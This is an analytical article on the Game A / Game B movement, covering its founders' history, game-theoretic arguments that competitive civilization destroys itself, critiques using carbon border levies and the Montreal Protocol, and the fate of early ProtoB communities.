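# Game A and Game B: the argument that competitive civilization destroys itself and needs a cooperative successor

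## What do "Game A" and "Game B" mean, and where did the terms come from?

Game A means current civilization, in which groups gain advantage over one another at the expense of outsiders or shared resources. Game B means a hoped-for successor in which what benefits one party does not harm others, and also the loose movement promoting that idea. Both terms come from a small, mostly American circle that Jim Rutt, a retired internet executive, convened in 2012. Jordan Hall (earlier Greenhall), a technology entrepreneur, supplied much of the theory, which Daniel Schmachtenberger and Forrest Landry later extended. The biologist Bret Weinstein helped publicize the idea. These proponents argue that competition between groups with ever stronger technology must end in catastrophe, so people need another way of organizing themselves.

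### What the two words cover

Hall gave a long account of Game A in August 2019 on Rutt's podcast, The Jim Rutt Show (*Transcript of Episode 8*, 2019). In his account, people lived for most of their history in foraging bands small enough for everyone to know everyone. Once the habitable land had filled up, the main pressure on a band came from other people rather than nature. Game A was the set of tools for dealing with this pressure, including fixed social roles, hierarchy, writing and farming. It had to let a group make a living from nature, withstand rival groups, and stop its members from cheating once there were too many of them to know one another personally. Hall puts its start near the beginnings of agriculture, so he sees ancient Rome and the present world economy as versions of the same game.

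In a 2025 interview, Rutt and the interviewer Rufus Pollock instead traced Game A to the Treaty of Westphalia, according to Life Itself's *Jim Rutt*. Many historians treat that 1648 settlement as the origin of the system of sovereign states. The later date leaves only one example of Game A to learn from, the current one, whereas dating it to the start of farming would include many societies that have already ended.

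Game B is harder to define, and its advocates mostly prefer it that way. Jonathan Rowson, a writer who appeared four times on Rutt's podcast, quotes several definitions from the community's wiki. One compares Game B to a flag on a hilltop that marks the way to an "omni-win" civilization, in which everyone gains and people flourish as fully as they can. Another defines it as any cooperative system that can outcompete exploitative systems by attracting willing participants. This definition is more useful because an observer could at least check whether a given community meets it. Rutt called Game B the "fifth attractor", an attractor being a state that a system tends to settle into. In Rowson's summary, the other four were neofeudalism, neofascism, religious fundamentalism and collapse.

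In a later episode of The Jim Rutt Show, Hall gave one of his own short definitions, describing Game B as the capacity to deal with complexity without resorting to complicated systems. The distinction between complex and complicated comes from the management theorist Dave Snowden. Engineers can take apart and reassemble a complicated thing, such as an airliner, but nobody can do that with a complex thing, such as a hummingbird. Hall's complaint is that Game A relies on rulebooks and fixed roles to govern living people, and these break when people find ways round them.

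He also warns that anyone who defines Game B with concepts inherited from Game A may get it wrong from the start. Rutt thought a blurred definition was appropriate for a project that was still exploring. That is a fair defence of a research programme, but it gives weak support to any promise that Game B would escape Game A's failures, because such a promise can't be tested until the design is settled.

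### Why competition can trap everyone

The founders reason about both games with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Its best-known puzzle, the prisoner's dilemma, is named after a story about two arrested partners in crime, each of whom does better by informing on the other. The same structure fits two neighbouring states that must each decide whether to arm. Each cell in the table gives State 1's payoff first and State 2's second, and higher numbers are better.

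| | State 2 holds back | State 2 arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State 1 arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose State 2 holds back. State 1 then gets 3 by holding back too, and 5 by arming. Suppose instead that State 2 arms: State 1 gets 0 by holding back and 1 by arming. Arming pays better either way. State 2 faces the same sums, so both arm and get 1 each, when both could have had 3. Neither has to be stupid or malicious for this to happen. (Game theorists call arming "defecting" and holding back "cooperating", whatever the story.)

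Holding back can become the better choice when the game is repeated. Suppose State 2 plays tit for tat, holding back in the first round and then copying State 1's previous move. Over *n* rounds, State 1 scores 3*n* if it always holds back. If it always arms, it scores 5 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for a total of *n* + 4. Holding back gives the higher total from the third round on, and after ten rounds it leads by 30 to 14. The states must not know which round is the last, or each has a reason to arm in it.

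Hall builds on this in *Game B with Jim Rutt and Jordan Hall*, an episode of the Denizen podcast hosted by Jenny Stefanotti. He argues that tit for tat prevails in groups of up to about 150 people because members meet repeatedly and remember how others behaved. That figure is the Dunbar number, anthropologist Robin Dunbar's estimate of how many people one person can keep track of. In larger groups, people deal increasingly with near-strangers, so each meeting starts to resemble a single round and defection becomes the better strategy.

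Stefanotti had already mentioned laws and courts, the remedy that large societies found long ago. In the table, a fine of 3 for arming lowers the 5 to 2 and the 1 to −2, so holding back becomes the better choice whatever the neighbour does. Size alone therefore does not make cooperation fail. Much of Hall's case that Game A must end depends on the further claim that this kind of policing always decays.

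A multipolar trap is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, in which each competitor must do something that harms everyone because those who abstain lose to those who don't. Suppose ten companies can each skip a safety precaution. Skipping it gains a company 4 points but takes 1 point from each of the ten, including itself. Each company is therefore 3 points better off skipping it, whatever the other nine do. If all ten skip it, each ends up with 4 − 10 = −6, whereas each would have 0 if none did. If only one company takes the precaution, it gets −9 and its nine rivals get −5 each. Tit for tat works poorly here because a company that retaliates by skipping the precaution harms the eight other companies as well as the offender.

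Hall described such a trap, without using the term, on The Jim Rutt Show. He said that researchers at Google know they are in an AI arms race that makes them reckless, but feel unable to slow down because somebody else would overtake them. Rutt added that the same logic applies between countries, with China as the rival. Hall sees this logic as the foundation of Game A. Schmachtenberger calls such contests "rivalrous", meaning that one side can win by harming another side or the commons. (Economists use the word more narrowly, for a good that only one person can use at a time.) The blogger Scott Alexander calls the competitive pressure itself "Moloch".

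### A paper, a party and a whiteboard

Rutt told Denizen that his doubts began in 1994, when he was chief technology officer of a multinational publisher. He saw a widening wealth gap and weakening social ties, and decided that the system he worked in was rotten, though he had no remedy. After selling his last company in 2000, he went to the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complexity science, the study of how simple parts give rise to complex wholes. He said the main thing he learned there was how little anyone can predict about a system as complex as a society.

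Hall arrived at the institute as a young trustee. After a board meeting in about 2008, the two men talked for three or four hours and found they saw the world's troubles in much the same way. Hall had come to the subject through the 2008 financial crisis, and he already saw signs that Western political systems were breaking down. They kept talking, off and on, for another three or four years.

In 2012 Rutt stepped down as the institute's chairman and moved back to Virginia, as he recounted on the podcast No Way Out. That year he also wrote 64 loosely organized pages on what was wrong and what might help, which the group later called the Rutt Doc. Hall was the first to receive it. A few more readers joined in by email and then in an online workspace, and in September 2012 eight or nine people flew to Staunton, Virginia, to decide what to do. They decided to start a political party, though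 Rutt admits they knew nothing about the subject.

Members flew back to Staunton about every six weeks. By the end of 2012 there were 25 or 30 of them at the core, and they had launched the Emancipation Party with a website, a written platform and a membership scheme that Rutt later judged too complicated. The platform proposed:

- a "citizenship wage", which is essentially a universal basic income
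- a new monetary system and a rebuilt financial one
- radical transparency
- an end to the war on drugs

Years later, Rutt still thought the ideas were excellent, but he had come to think it was naive to believe that adding ten reforms to the existing nation-state and economy would fix the world.

On a 24-foot whiteboard in the Staunton office, Hall drew the party and a ramp leading up to it, which represented how people would join. The ramp became Game B. Over the following meetings, most of the group lost interest in the party. They reasoned that technology was changing and the earth's limits were approaching faster than existing institutions could adapt, and that new laws would not fix that. They now wanted a new "social operating system" for a whole civilization, which no party elected under a constitution has the authority to install. Only a few members, including Rutt, still cared about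 the party, and it withered.

This change of purpose probably explains why the sources give different starting dates. Rutt's account begins in 2012. Rebel Wisdom, an outlet that interviewed several of the founders in 2019, gives 2013 and adds that the name came later. Hall said on The Jim Rutt Show that in about 2013 he and Rutt first stated the central problem of how to keep the cooperation of a small band while growing far beyond it, and Rutt agreed. Most likely, the group formed in 2012 and Game B became an aim in its own right some months later.

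It is unclear who coined the name, but Rutt credited Hall with working out Game B, with some help from Rutt himself, and Hall held the pen at the whiteboard. Rowson writes that the idea was by no means entirely Rutt's.

### The quarrel and "spore mode"

The community grew to perhaps a hundred people and then split up. Members had tried to build their own online platform from Reddit's source code and looked for philanthropic money. Their deepest disagreement was over what to change first. One faction held that better institutions would bring about Game B. The other put its hopes in better people and in "psychotechnologies," a term Hall borrows from the cognitive scientist John Vervaeke for human inventions that reshape the mind, from writing and accounting to prayer and meditation.

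Rutt leaned towards institutions. Hall has said that he too was comfortable with institutions, and that the thought of working on his own emotions frightened him. But he also said that the other camp clearly had a point, and that the militancy frustrated him. Both men later decided that this was a false choice, because institutions are made up of people and also shape them.

Rutt called a halt. He thought every member was good-hearted but the factions could not be reconciled, and he told everyone to go into "spore mode", named after the spores of ferns and fungi, which can lie in the ground for decades until conditions are right. Stefanotti places this in 2013 or 2014, which fits Rebel Wisdom's statement that the in-person project lasted a year.

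Rutt admitted to Denizen that the group had done no work on governance and had never even discussed it. He supposed they had expected governance to emerge by itself, but it did not. He saw the irony that people who wanted to design a civilization could not run a group of a hundred.

The failure also bears on the theory, because a hundred people is well under 150, the size below which Hall expects cooperation to come naturally. The comparison is loose, since members of a foraging band spend their whole lives together, while these people were scattered across the country and argued largely online. Still, the failure suggests that small numbers and goodwill are not enough. Stefanotti's kinder interpretation, which Rutt accepted, was that the group had been wrong to expect everyone to agree on something so large, and that dispersal may have suited the work better.

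### San Diego, the revival and Rutt's death

During the Staunton meetings, Hall had taken on a research project at Rutt's request, called Deep Code, to work out what Game A is. The project convinced him that civilization was heading for collapse and could not change course in time, so the urgent task was to build lifeboats. In San Diego he began working with Schmachtenberger and Landry, who had reached much the same conclusion by other routes. Schmachtenberger came from integral theory, a school that tries to fit science, psychology and spiritual traitions into a single framework, and Landry from his own philosophy. At first the three could barely understand one another, but they built a common language, and Rutt credited them with refining and expanding the theory developed at Staunton. Weinstein kept in looser touch, and Hall believes that Weinstein mentioned the idea on Joe Rogan's podcast.

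Around 2018 the term "Game B" began to spread on Twitter and Facebook, though no one had planned it. In 2014 Rutt had set up a Facebook group for veterans of Staunton to keep in touch, and it drew about one post a month. People searching for "Game B" now found the group, and its membership rose to several thousand, with 18 or 20 subgroups on topics such as parenting and education.

The two founders responded to the revival differently. On The Jim Rutt Show, Hall at first welcomed it as strangers collaborating on something good without any direction from above. By the time of the Denizen conversation, he was less enthusiastic. He said that people with a talent for marketing had seen value in the label, and that the idea had become less accurate as it gained publicity. He had essentially no connection with the online movement. Rutt stayed involved. He wanted practice more than further theory,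 and put his hopes in ProtoBs, experimental communities that try to live by Game B principles inside present society. He was also executive producer of a film, *An Initiation to Game~B*, and had begun a book on the subject, according to his introduction on the podcast Clearer Thinking.

Rutt did not finish the book. Doctors found brain cancer in late autumn 2025 and gave him six to twelve months. He told Life Itself in early March while setting up for an interview, and asked to keep it out of the recording. He died on 27 May 2026, aged 72, having worked on the book up to the end, according to Life Itself's *In Memoriam Jim Rutt*. Earlier that year he had given an acquaintance a glimpse of a series of essays on Game B and discussed hiring them to draw the figures. In a comment on Rowson's obituary, the acquaintance wrote that the essays clarified the whole subject, and hoped that Rutt's family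 would release what they could of the unfinished parts.

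## Why is Game A said to destroy itself, and does the argument hold?

Hall and Schmachtenberger both think that Game A is self-terminating, meaning that the way it works will inevitably end it. Hall points to history, in which civilizations of this type keep collapsing because of the same few faults. Schmachtenberger reasons that competition keeps making rivals more powerful, so the harm they do must eventually exceed what the world can absorb.

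### How states replaced bands

In Hall's account on The Jim Rutt Show, people perfected a way of working together in small bands about 75,000 years ago. A band could then move from the coast to grassland or desert and, within two or three generations, invent the tools and customs it needed to thrive there. Rutt added the anthropologist Christopher Boehm's view that weapons let two weaker members kill a dominant one, so bands could stop members who tried to take control.

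Rutt said that bands tended to split in two as they approached the Dunbar number, which Dunbar extrapolated from the brains of monkeys and apes. Statisticians later found very wide margins of error around his figure, but Hall's argument requires only that there be some group size beyond which people can no longer monitor one another.

States got past that size through hierarchy, and Rutt thinks they needed a small, loyal military caste to overcome the bands' resistance to bosses. A state could feed, defend and police far more people than a band could, so its neighbours had to flee, submit or build a state of their own. People couldn't peacefully return to foraging either, because farming soon supported more people than foraging could.

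Hall backs this up with genetics, saying that about 90% of male lines died out around the start of farming because the new civilizations slaughtered their neighbours and absorbed the women. Geneticists have found a sharp narrowing of male lines after farming began, but they disagree about the cause. If some clans simply had many more surviving sons than others, generation after generation, the genetic pattern would look much the same.

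### Hall's "three plus one" faults

Hall lists three faults that keep bringing such civilizations down, plus a new one, exponential technology, which makes the next fall far more dangerous.

One fault is that insiders cheat. Families and cliques look for gaps in the formal rules, officials add more rules to close them, and the new rules open new gaps. Hall says that Chinese dynasties typically worked well for three or four generations, until some group of insiders, perhaps the eunuchs, learned to exploit the system. He thinks every Game A society eventually collapses, either from the cheating or from the measures against it.

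Drawing on Joseph Tainter's book *The Collapse of Complex Societies*, Hall argues that Game A has another fault: a society comes to depend on tools that cost more and more to maintain. Hall says that getting oil out of the ground in nineteenth-century Pennsylvania may have taken only a shovel and a bucket, but now it takes deep-water rigs, pipelines, tankers and navies. People use up the easy resources first, so over time they spend more on upkeep and get less in return.

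Rivals help bring a civilization down by copying its techniques, which is easier than inventing them. Hall describes how the Germanic peoples on Rome's border spent six generations adopting the best Roman technology while Rome decayed from within. He thinks all three faults occurred together when the Bronze Age civilizations of the eastern Mediterranean collapsed.

All this explains how particular states fall, but it doesn't show that Game A itself must end, because on Hall's own account new states rise from the ruins and recover much of the old ones' knowledge. To show that Game A must end, Hall needs his "plus one". He argues that civilization is now a single global system with weapons that could wreck all of it, so there may be nobody left outside to start again. He also estimates that pre-industrial farming could now feed only about one billion of the world's eight billion people.

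The claim that policing always decays is also weaker than Hall's examples suggest. Britain's civil service ran largely on patronage until the nineteenth century. Open competitive examinations became the normal way in from 1870, and that reform did not require a collapse first. Hall could reply that the decay will eventually return, but that prediction is hard to test because it sets no date.

He did once give a date, guessing in August 2019 that China, which he saw as perhaps the last gasp of Game A, would collapse in about seven years. Those seven years have passed, and the Chinese state has not collapsed. The wrong guess is a reason to distrust the theory's predictions about when collapse will come, though it doesn't refute the theory.

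### Schmachtenberger's argument from growing power

Schmachtenberger set out his version in 2019, in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Episode 7*. It comes down to five premises:

1. Evolution keeps predators and prey roughly in balance. If lions get faster, they catch the slower gazelles, the faster gazelles breed, and gazelles get faster too.
2. Technology breaks that balance. People can grasp why a sharp stone cuts and then make a sharper one, without waiting for their genes to change. A trawler's mile-long net can take far more fish than any orca, and the fish have no time to adapt.
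3. Rivals copy each new advantage and improve on it, so nobody stays ahead for long and everyone's power compounds.
4. Rivalrous contests harm outsiders or the commons, and the harm grows with the contestants' power.
5. The world is finite and can absorb only so much harm.

It follows that rivalry combined with exponential technology must eventually destroy the civilization that contains it. Schmachtenberger adds that nobody can stop the technology, so only the rivalry can change. *How Not to Go Extinct*, a page on his website Civilization Emerging, quotes his conclusion: "we either figure out anti-rivalry or we go extinct". By anti-rivalry he means arrangements in which one person's gain is also everyone else's.

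If harm compounds, a bigger world or a gentler start makes surprisingly little difference to when it passes the limit. Suppose, for illustration, that rivals now do a thousandth of the harm the world can absorb, and that the harm doubles every 20 years. Ten doublings multiply it by 1,024, so it passes the limit in about 200 years. Starting at a millionth would add only another 200 years.

But those figures depend on harm growing as fast as power, which premise 4 has to establish. Total harm is the amount of power people use multiplied by the harm per unit. If power doubles every 20 years while the harm per unit halves, the total stays the same. Schmachtenberger's definition of a rivalrous contest allows for this, since it requires only that a side *can* win by harming others. Two steelmakers, for example, may compete fiercely under a law that stops either of them from poisoning the river.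 Yet later in the conversation he treats such contests as *necessarily* harmful, so his case depends on showing that such laws can't last.

### Two more causes, and a missing proof

Schmachtenberger calls rivalry multiplied by technology a "generator function", his term for an underlying cause of many different catastrophic risks. He thinks dealing with the risks one at a time achieves little, because the same cause will soon produce another. On the podcast he named two more generator functions.

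One is that people replace self-repairing natural systems with fragile built ones. A burnt house, unlike a burnt forest, doesn't grow back. On the podcast Future Thinkers, he described a forest as a set of closed loops, in which whatever dies feeds something else. Industry leaves the loops open, so it depletes resources such as fish stocks and piles up waste such as plastic in the sea. Built systems also depend on one another over great distances, so a failure in one place can stop production in many others. He said the computer he was speaking on had taken six continents to make.

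The other is that solutions tend to have side effects larger than the problems they solve. The internal combustion engine rid cities of horse dung but contributed to climate change. Schmachtenberger attributes this to inventors aiming at one or two measures of success while their inventions affect everything around them. He called checking a technology's safety "NP hard", a computer science term for problems at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. He never defined the problem that is supposed to be hard, so the term is a metaphor rather than a result. Engineers also rarely need a perfect answer, and they can test a product in stages and withdraw it if it proves unsafe.

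Leaded petrol both supports and weakens Schmachtenberger's argument. *Part I*, an essay on progress from the Consilience Project, which he works on, recounts how the chemist Thomas Midgley cured engine knock in 1921 by adding a lead compound to fuel. In 1979 alone, American cars released more than 200 million pounds of lead into the air. The last country to allow leaded petrol for cars banned it in 2021. A century is a very long time, but governments did largely correct the problem while carmakers and states were still competing.

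On the podcast, Schmachtenberger said he could prove that the three causes account for every catastrophic risk, but that it would take longer than they had. He does not appear to have published such a proof. Civilization Emerging's *Solving The Generator Functions Of Existential Risk* gives only two causes, limits the claim to "human induced" risks, and doesn't prove it. *Critical Factors*, also from Civilization Emerging, makes the weaker claim of "[Almost] all" catastrophic risks and gives a longer list of example causes, including short-term incentives. It also lists volcanoes, solar storms and asteroids among the dangers. A solar storm might do most of its damage because we rely on electricity grids, but a big enough asteroid would kill people under any social system.

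Even a complete list of causes would not show that people must remove them. Every house fire needs oxygen, yet fire safety consists mostly of alarms, wiring rules and less flammable furniture. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* agrees with Schmachtenberger that people focus too narrowly on separate hazards, and argues that catastrophe can result from several processes that look harmless in isolation. But its conclusion is more modest than his, namely that governments should consider a wider range of policies.

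### Can a carbon tax hold?

Rutt put the case for ordinary reform to Schmachtenberger, though he said it might not be his own view. He argued that governments could get money out of politics, make polluters pay for the damage they do, and learn from Elinor Ostrom, the political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources. Schmachtenberger called this "formally impossible".

He agreed that markets need governments, since a market can't escape a multipolar trap on its own. But judges, politicians and lobbyists have careers and incomes to protect, so the incentives that the law is meant to restrain end up shaping it. A company facing a costly rule can fund a candidate who opposes it or move its headquarters abroad. Rutt noted that the economist Mancur Olson had made a similar argument, that a small group with a lot at stake tends to beat a large public in which each person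 has little to lose.

Rutt then proposed a carbon tax of $50 a ton, rising by $10 a year for 15 years to $200. When Schmachtenberger objected that other countries would refuse to join and would undercut those that did, Rutt added a tariff on imports equal to the carbon tax their producers had avoided. Schmachtenberger replied that Brazil or Russia could still buy untaxed Chinese goods, so China would keep growing and voters in the taxed country would demand repeal.

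Rutt called his tariff a partial fix, and that seems right. Suppose that making a ton of steel releases two tons of carbon dioxide, and the home country taxes carbon dioxide at $50 a ton. The home producer then pays $100 in tax on each ton of steel. A $100 tariff cancels the advantage of untaxed foreign steel in the home market, but that steel is still $100 cheaper to supply in Brazil, which doesn't charge the tariff. How much the tariff fixes depends on how badly exporters want to sell to the countries that charge it.

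The European Union now has something close to Rutt's tariff. Its carbon border levy has been fully in force since January 2026 (Neder, 2026, *A guide to the EU CBAM*) and applies the EU's carbon price to imports of energy-intensive goods such as steel, cement, aluminium and fertiliser. Importers can deduct carbon prices already paid abroad, and the rules explicitly include Turkey's emissions trading system (Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). If the EU price were €80 and the exporting country charged €30, the importer would owe €50. A government that charges nothing lets the EU collect the full €80, so it has a reason to start charging.

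The Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026) describes repeated protests from India and South Africa against the EU's carbon border levy, which Europe imposed on its own, and renewed tension over it at the COP30 climate summit in November 2025. But the repeal that Schmachtenberger expected has not happened. On 1 December 2026 EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to strengthen the levy, according to the Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026).

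Eleven months is too short a time to tell whether the levy lowers the world's emissions. In *UK and EU carbon border rules reshape steel trade flows*, Silva (2026) quotes a consultant at EY who sees the British and European levies already changing who sells steel to whom. That could mean cleaner production, or it could mean that exporters send their cleanest steel to Europe and the rest elsewhere, which is roughly the leak Schmachtenberger predicted. Emissions from industrial plants in the EU's carbon market fell by 3.3% in 2025, as Silva reported in *EU industrial emissions fall as Commission outlines proposed CBAM extension* (2026), but that was before the levy took full effect.

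### Shared pastures and the ozone layer

Ostrom documented communities that had kept pastures, forests and irrigation canals productive for centuries while surrounded by markets and rival states. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let each household send only as many cows to the summer pasture as it could feed through the winter. Neighbours could check this easily, and offenders paid fines. Törbel had about 600 people, four times the Dunbar number, and irrigators around Valencia managed canals shared by thousands of farms. These cases show that a commons can survive rivalry in the wider economy, but Ostrom also recorded failures, and none of her successes was global, so they don't prove that a global commons is manageable.

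Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Any country that stayed out could have gone on making the chemicals cheaply, but the treaty restricted trade in them with non-members, and a fund helped poorer countries to switch. The ozone layer is now recovering. When scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas were rising again, other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell back within a few years.

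This was an easier problem than carbon because few companies made the chemicals and substitutes were within reach. The example still refutes "formally impossible", if Schmachtenberger meant that rival states can never escape such a trap by agreement.

Schmachtenberger's best examples are threats that the cases of shared pastures and trade treaties don't address. One villager grazing an extra cow does little damage, as does one factory leaking a banned gas, so everyone else has time to notice and respond. A single engineered pandemic might leave no such time. Schmachtenberger also pointed out that law depends on being able to force people to obey it. Nobody can safely force a nuclear power to disarm, and he feared that small groups or even individuals would soon have weapons that made them just as dangerous to confront.

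### What "bound to end" requires

These figures illustrate how much the argument's proponents have to prove, and do not come from Schmachtenberger or Hall. If the risk of a civilization-ending catastrophe is 1% every year, the chance of getting through a century is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Over longer periods, that chance approaches zero. In the other two rows, the risk also starts at 1% but then falls.

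| Yearly risk | Chance of surviving 100 years | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% every year | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1% at first, halving every 20 years | 75% | 74.5% | 74.5% |
| 1% in year 1, 1/2% in year 2, 1/3% in year 3, and so on | 95% | 93% | 0 |

In the middle row, the yearly risks add up to only about 0.29 over all future time, so a civilization would probably survive indefinitely. In the other rows the sum grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain eventually, though it may take a very long time. With the risks in the bottom row, a civilization would still have about an 87% chance of lasting a million years.

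Game A is bound to destroy itself only if its institutions can't reduce the risk of catastrophe fast enough and keep it low. Hall's argument that rules decay and Schmachtenberger's argument that weapons keep getting cheaper are good reasons to fear that they can't, but neither man has shown it. Game B would also have to reduce the risk fast enough and keep it low, because ending rivalry would not prevent laboratory accidents or asteroid impacts.

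## How is Game B supposed to work, and how could it replace Game A?

Advocates of Game B broadly agree on four features, which the online course *A Journey to GameB* lists in a text adapted from an essay by Rutt. Game B should be self-organized, so people start things without waiting for orders. It should be network-oriented, so groups deal directly with one another, and decentralized, so no single centre holds power. It should also be metastable, meaning it keeps its character for perhaps a few hundred years while constantly adapting.

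On The Jim Rutt Show in late 2019, Rutt described metastability as a goal, whereas the other features are parts of the design. Those features don't guarantee metastability. The early web was also self-organized, networked and decentralized, but a handful of companies dominated it within about 20 years. Game B therefore needs a way to stop power from concentrating again. Rutt looks for one in the size of communities and the rules between them, Hall in how people cooperate, and Schmachtenberger in ownership.

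### Small communities joined by protocols

Rutt starts from face-to-face communities of about the Dunbar number of people, or at most ten times that. He also wants the benefits of scale, because foragers were often hungry and had only stone tools. In the course, units called "Dunbars", of up to 150 adults each, manage local matters such as housing and food. Several Dunbars make up a ProtoB, and a successful ProtoB might eventually have millions of members.

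Each community has a "membrane", Rutt's word for its rules about what may enter and leave. Communities interact through protocols, which are shared rules for exchanging messages, goods and people. Rutt models these on TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that lets very different computers exchange data over the internet. He told Denizen that people should settle the protocols before they build any technology, and that it is naive to expect a better Facebook to coordinate the world.

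The comparison with the internet is limited because a router passes on data regardless of its contents, while a village has a stake in how much water the village upstream takes from the river. A protocol can help the two villages communicate, but somebody still has to decide how much water each one gets and enforce that decision.

### Coherence and Civium

For Rutt, coherence is a group's ability to act effectively through shared knowledge, trust and good faith. Hall adds that belonging to the group must also increase each member's autonomy. An ant colony fails this test because it grows by limiting what each ant can do, and Hall thinks Game A did much the same to people. Rutt admitted that the word "coherence" made him think of a cult. He prefers "coherent pluralism", in which members agree on some things and leave one another free on the rest.

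Rutt said that he often reaches coherence with one other person, but finds it harder with three or four and hopeless in a video call with 25. Game B would need it among millions. Hall calls this the "hard problem" of Game B, and in late 2019 he said that nobody had even a vaguely good approach to it. He offered an image of soap bubbles that stay together in the calm part of a current, then wondered aloud whether he had said anything at all. Rutt called the image evocative rather than descriptive. The founders are right to be frank about this, but coherence among millions is central to their plan, and they don't explain how to achieve it.

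Hall's Civium idea is about where people should live, which is an easier part of the problem. Cities tend to produce more inventions and wealth per person as they grow, partly because more people meet. Hall thinks people can now do much of their collaborating online, so they could live in small communities without giving it up. He imagined one group in the forest near Santa Cruz working with another in southern France. Members might also meet in person every few months, because he has found that people who have spent time together work much better online afterwards.

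The pandemic was a rough test of this idea. When office workers could work from home, many left the centres of big American cities, but they mostly moved to the suburbs. Either they did not want to live in villages of 150 people or they had no such villages to move to. Civium also leaves open how millions of scattered people would govern themselves.

### Must private property go?

Schmachtenberger doubts that rivalry can end while private property lasts. If one person owns a scarce thing, other people can't freely use it, so everyone has a reason to compete to own it. His alternative is shared access, which is how supermarket trolleys already work. Shoppers don't bring their own, and nobody goes without as long as the shop has enough for its busiest hour.

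That could work for cars and power tools, which sit idle most of the time. It is harder to see how it would work for houses with a sea view, because nobody can make enough of them. Somebody would have to choose who lived in them, and people would then compete for that person's favour. Private property also does not always ruin what people share. The villagers of Törbel owned their houses and fields privately, and their rules for their shared summer pasture lasted for centuries.

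Rutt wanted some ProtoBs to try complete economic equality, others partial equality and others none, and then to compare the results.

### The fifth attractor and the timetable

Rutt wanted the experiments to begin before Game A failed, because he thought a society could change suddenly, like a marble knocked out of a bowl. After a small knock the marble rolls back to the bottom, but a hard knock throws it into whatever other bowl is nearby. Rutt (2017), in *In Search of the 5th Attractor*, uses the example of a star that shines steadily for billions of years and then explodes. He thought the four states our society could fall into, from neofeudalism to collapse, were all bad, so people had to build a fifth in advance.

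For the same reason, the course advises against hastening Game A's collapse, and recommends supporting politicians who take climate change and nuclear war seriously. It sets out four stages, with dates that it calls extremely crude:

| Stage | Expected date | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| PreB | Already under way | People find one another, pay off debts and learn practical skills |
| ProtoB | First ones in 2021 or 2022 | Communities try to live by Game B principles, while relying on Game A for things such as hospitals and computer chips |
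| EarlyB | About 2045 | Two or three million people live in a territory where no nation-state has authority over them |
| Game B | About 2090 | Hundreds of millions of people make almost everything they need |

These dates require very fast growth. If the first ProtoB had opened in 2022 with 150 members, membership would have to grow by about 53% every year to reach 2.5 million people by 2045. The sociologist Rodney Stark estimated that early Christianity, one of the most successful movements in history, grew by about 40% a *decade*.

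Growth could also be abrupt. The course suggests that EarlyB might arise in a failed state like Somalia in the early 2000s, through a revolution, or through an elected government that gave up its authority over ProtoBs. Any of these might add many people at once, but some of those people would never have chosen Game B, which is supposed to spread by attracting willing participants.

### What became of the first ProtoBs

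Euvie Ivanova and Mike Gilliland, who host the Future Thinkers podcast, joined Rutt's ProtoB incubator with a plan for a "Smart Village" in the mountains of British Columbia. They explained in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of Currents 018* that they had found 107 acres and wanted to borrow two million Canadian dollars, mostly to buy the land. Up to 12 people would live there at first, and eventually up to 50 adults would. Many would earn their living online, and they would settle disputes by sitting in a circle and talking.

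Rutt asked practical questions about sewage, zoning and the supermarket. He estimated that the buildings would cost at least $100,000 per adult, or $5 million for 50 adults. He also warned that people who can earn a living online from anywhere are a fairly elite group. The founders said they preferred not to fix everything in advance, and he agreed.

The founders did not build the village on those 107 acres. In Future Thinkers' *Smart Village Updates*, they describe several months of trouble finding affordable land with the right zoning before they found a 400-acre site in another part of the province. According to Future Thinkers' *Smart Village*, they bought land in the summer of 2021 and began improving its infrastructure, expecting the project to take at least ten years. Future Thinkers now describes the site as a campsite, golf course and RV resort, and is looking for lenders to help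 restructure its debt and for investors in glamping domes, a food truck and a mobile sauna.

A campsite isn't yet a community living a whole Game B life, though it may be a sensible way to pay for a village. The first ProtoBs should already have opened by May 2023, but Rutt was still explaining that month how investors might fund their housing, in Mindplex's *Jim Rutt Explains How Housing Might Work In “Proto B” Communities* (2023). He suggested real estate investment trusts, companies that own property and pass most of the income to shareholders.

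### Living off Game A

The founders had a bolder fundraising idea, which they called "parasitizing" Game A. Game B groups would win at Game A's contests and spend the proceeds on building Game B. The process could fund itself if every dollar invested brought back more than a dollar. The course suggests a car repair business famous for its honesty and advertising agencies, though it notes that the agencies would require some cynicism from people who avoid advertising themselves.

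Hall wanted to aim higher than the older communes, which he said tried to live by selling coconut furniture. He imagined seven people with the best insight into AI working together in a Game B way and becoming perhaps three times as effective, which would give them a "decisive strategic advantage" over everyone else in the field. But earlier in the same conversation he had called the AI race reckless, and a team that wins the race also speeds it up.

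### Can a small Game B outgrow a large Game A?

Hall gave a numerical example in the same conversation. Game A starts with 1,000,000 units of power and gains 100,000 each period. Game B starts with 10,000 but grows by 10% a period. After 70 periods, Game A is still just ahead, by 8.0 million to 7.9 million. After 71, Game B leads by 8.7 million to 8.1 million, and its lead then grows quickly.

The arithmetic is right, but the result depends on how Game A grows. A gain of 100,000 on 1,000,000 is 10%, so both games start at the same rate. Game A's rate then falls, because its gain stays the same while its total rises, and by period 70 it is down to 1.25%. The outcome looks very different if Game A also compounds:

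| Game A's growth per period | When Game B overtakes |
|---|---|
| 100,000 units (Hall's example) | Between periods 70 and 71 |
| 5% | After about 99 periods |
| 9% | After about 504 periods |
| 10% | Never |

Hall says that Game A's technological power is accelerating, so he can't assume that it grows linearly. Rutt summarized the argument more carefully, saying only that Game B would have the higher exponent. If that is true, Game B eventually overtakes Game A, however small it starts.

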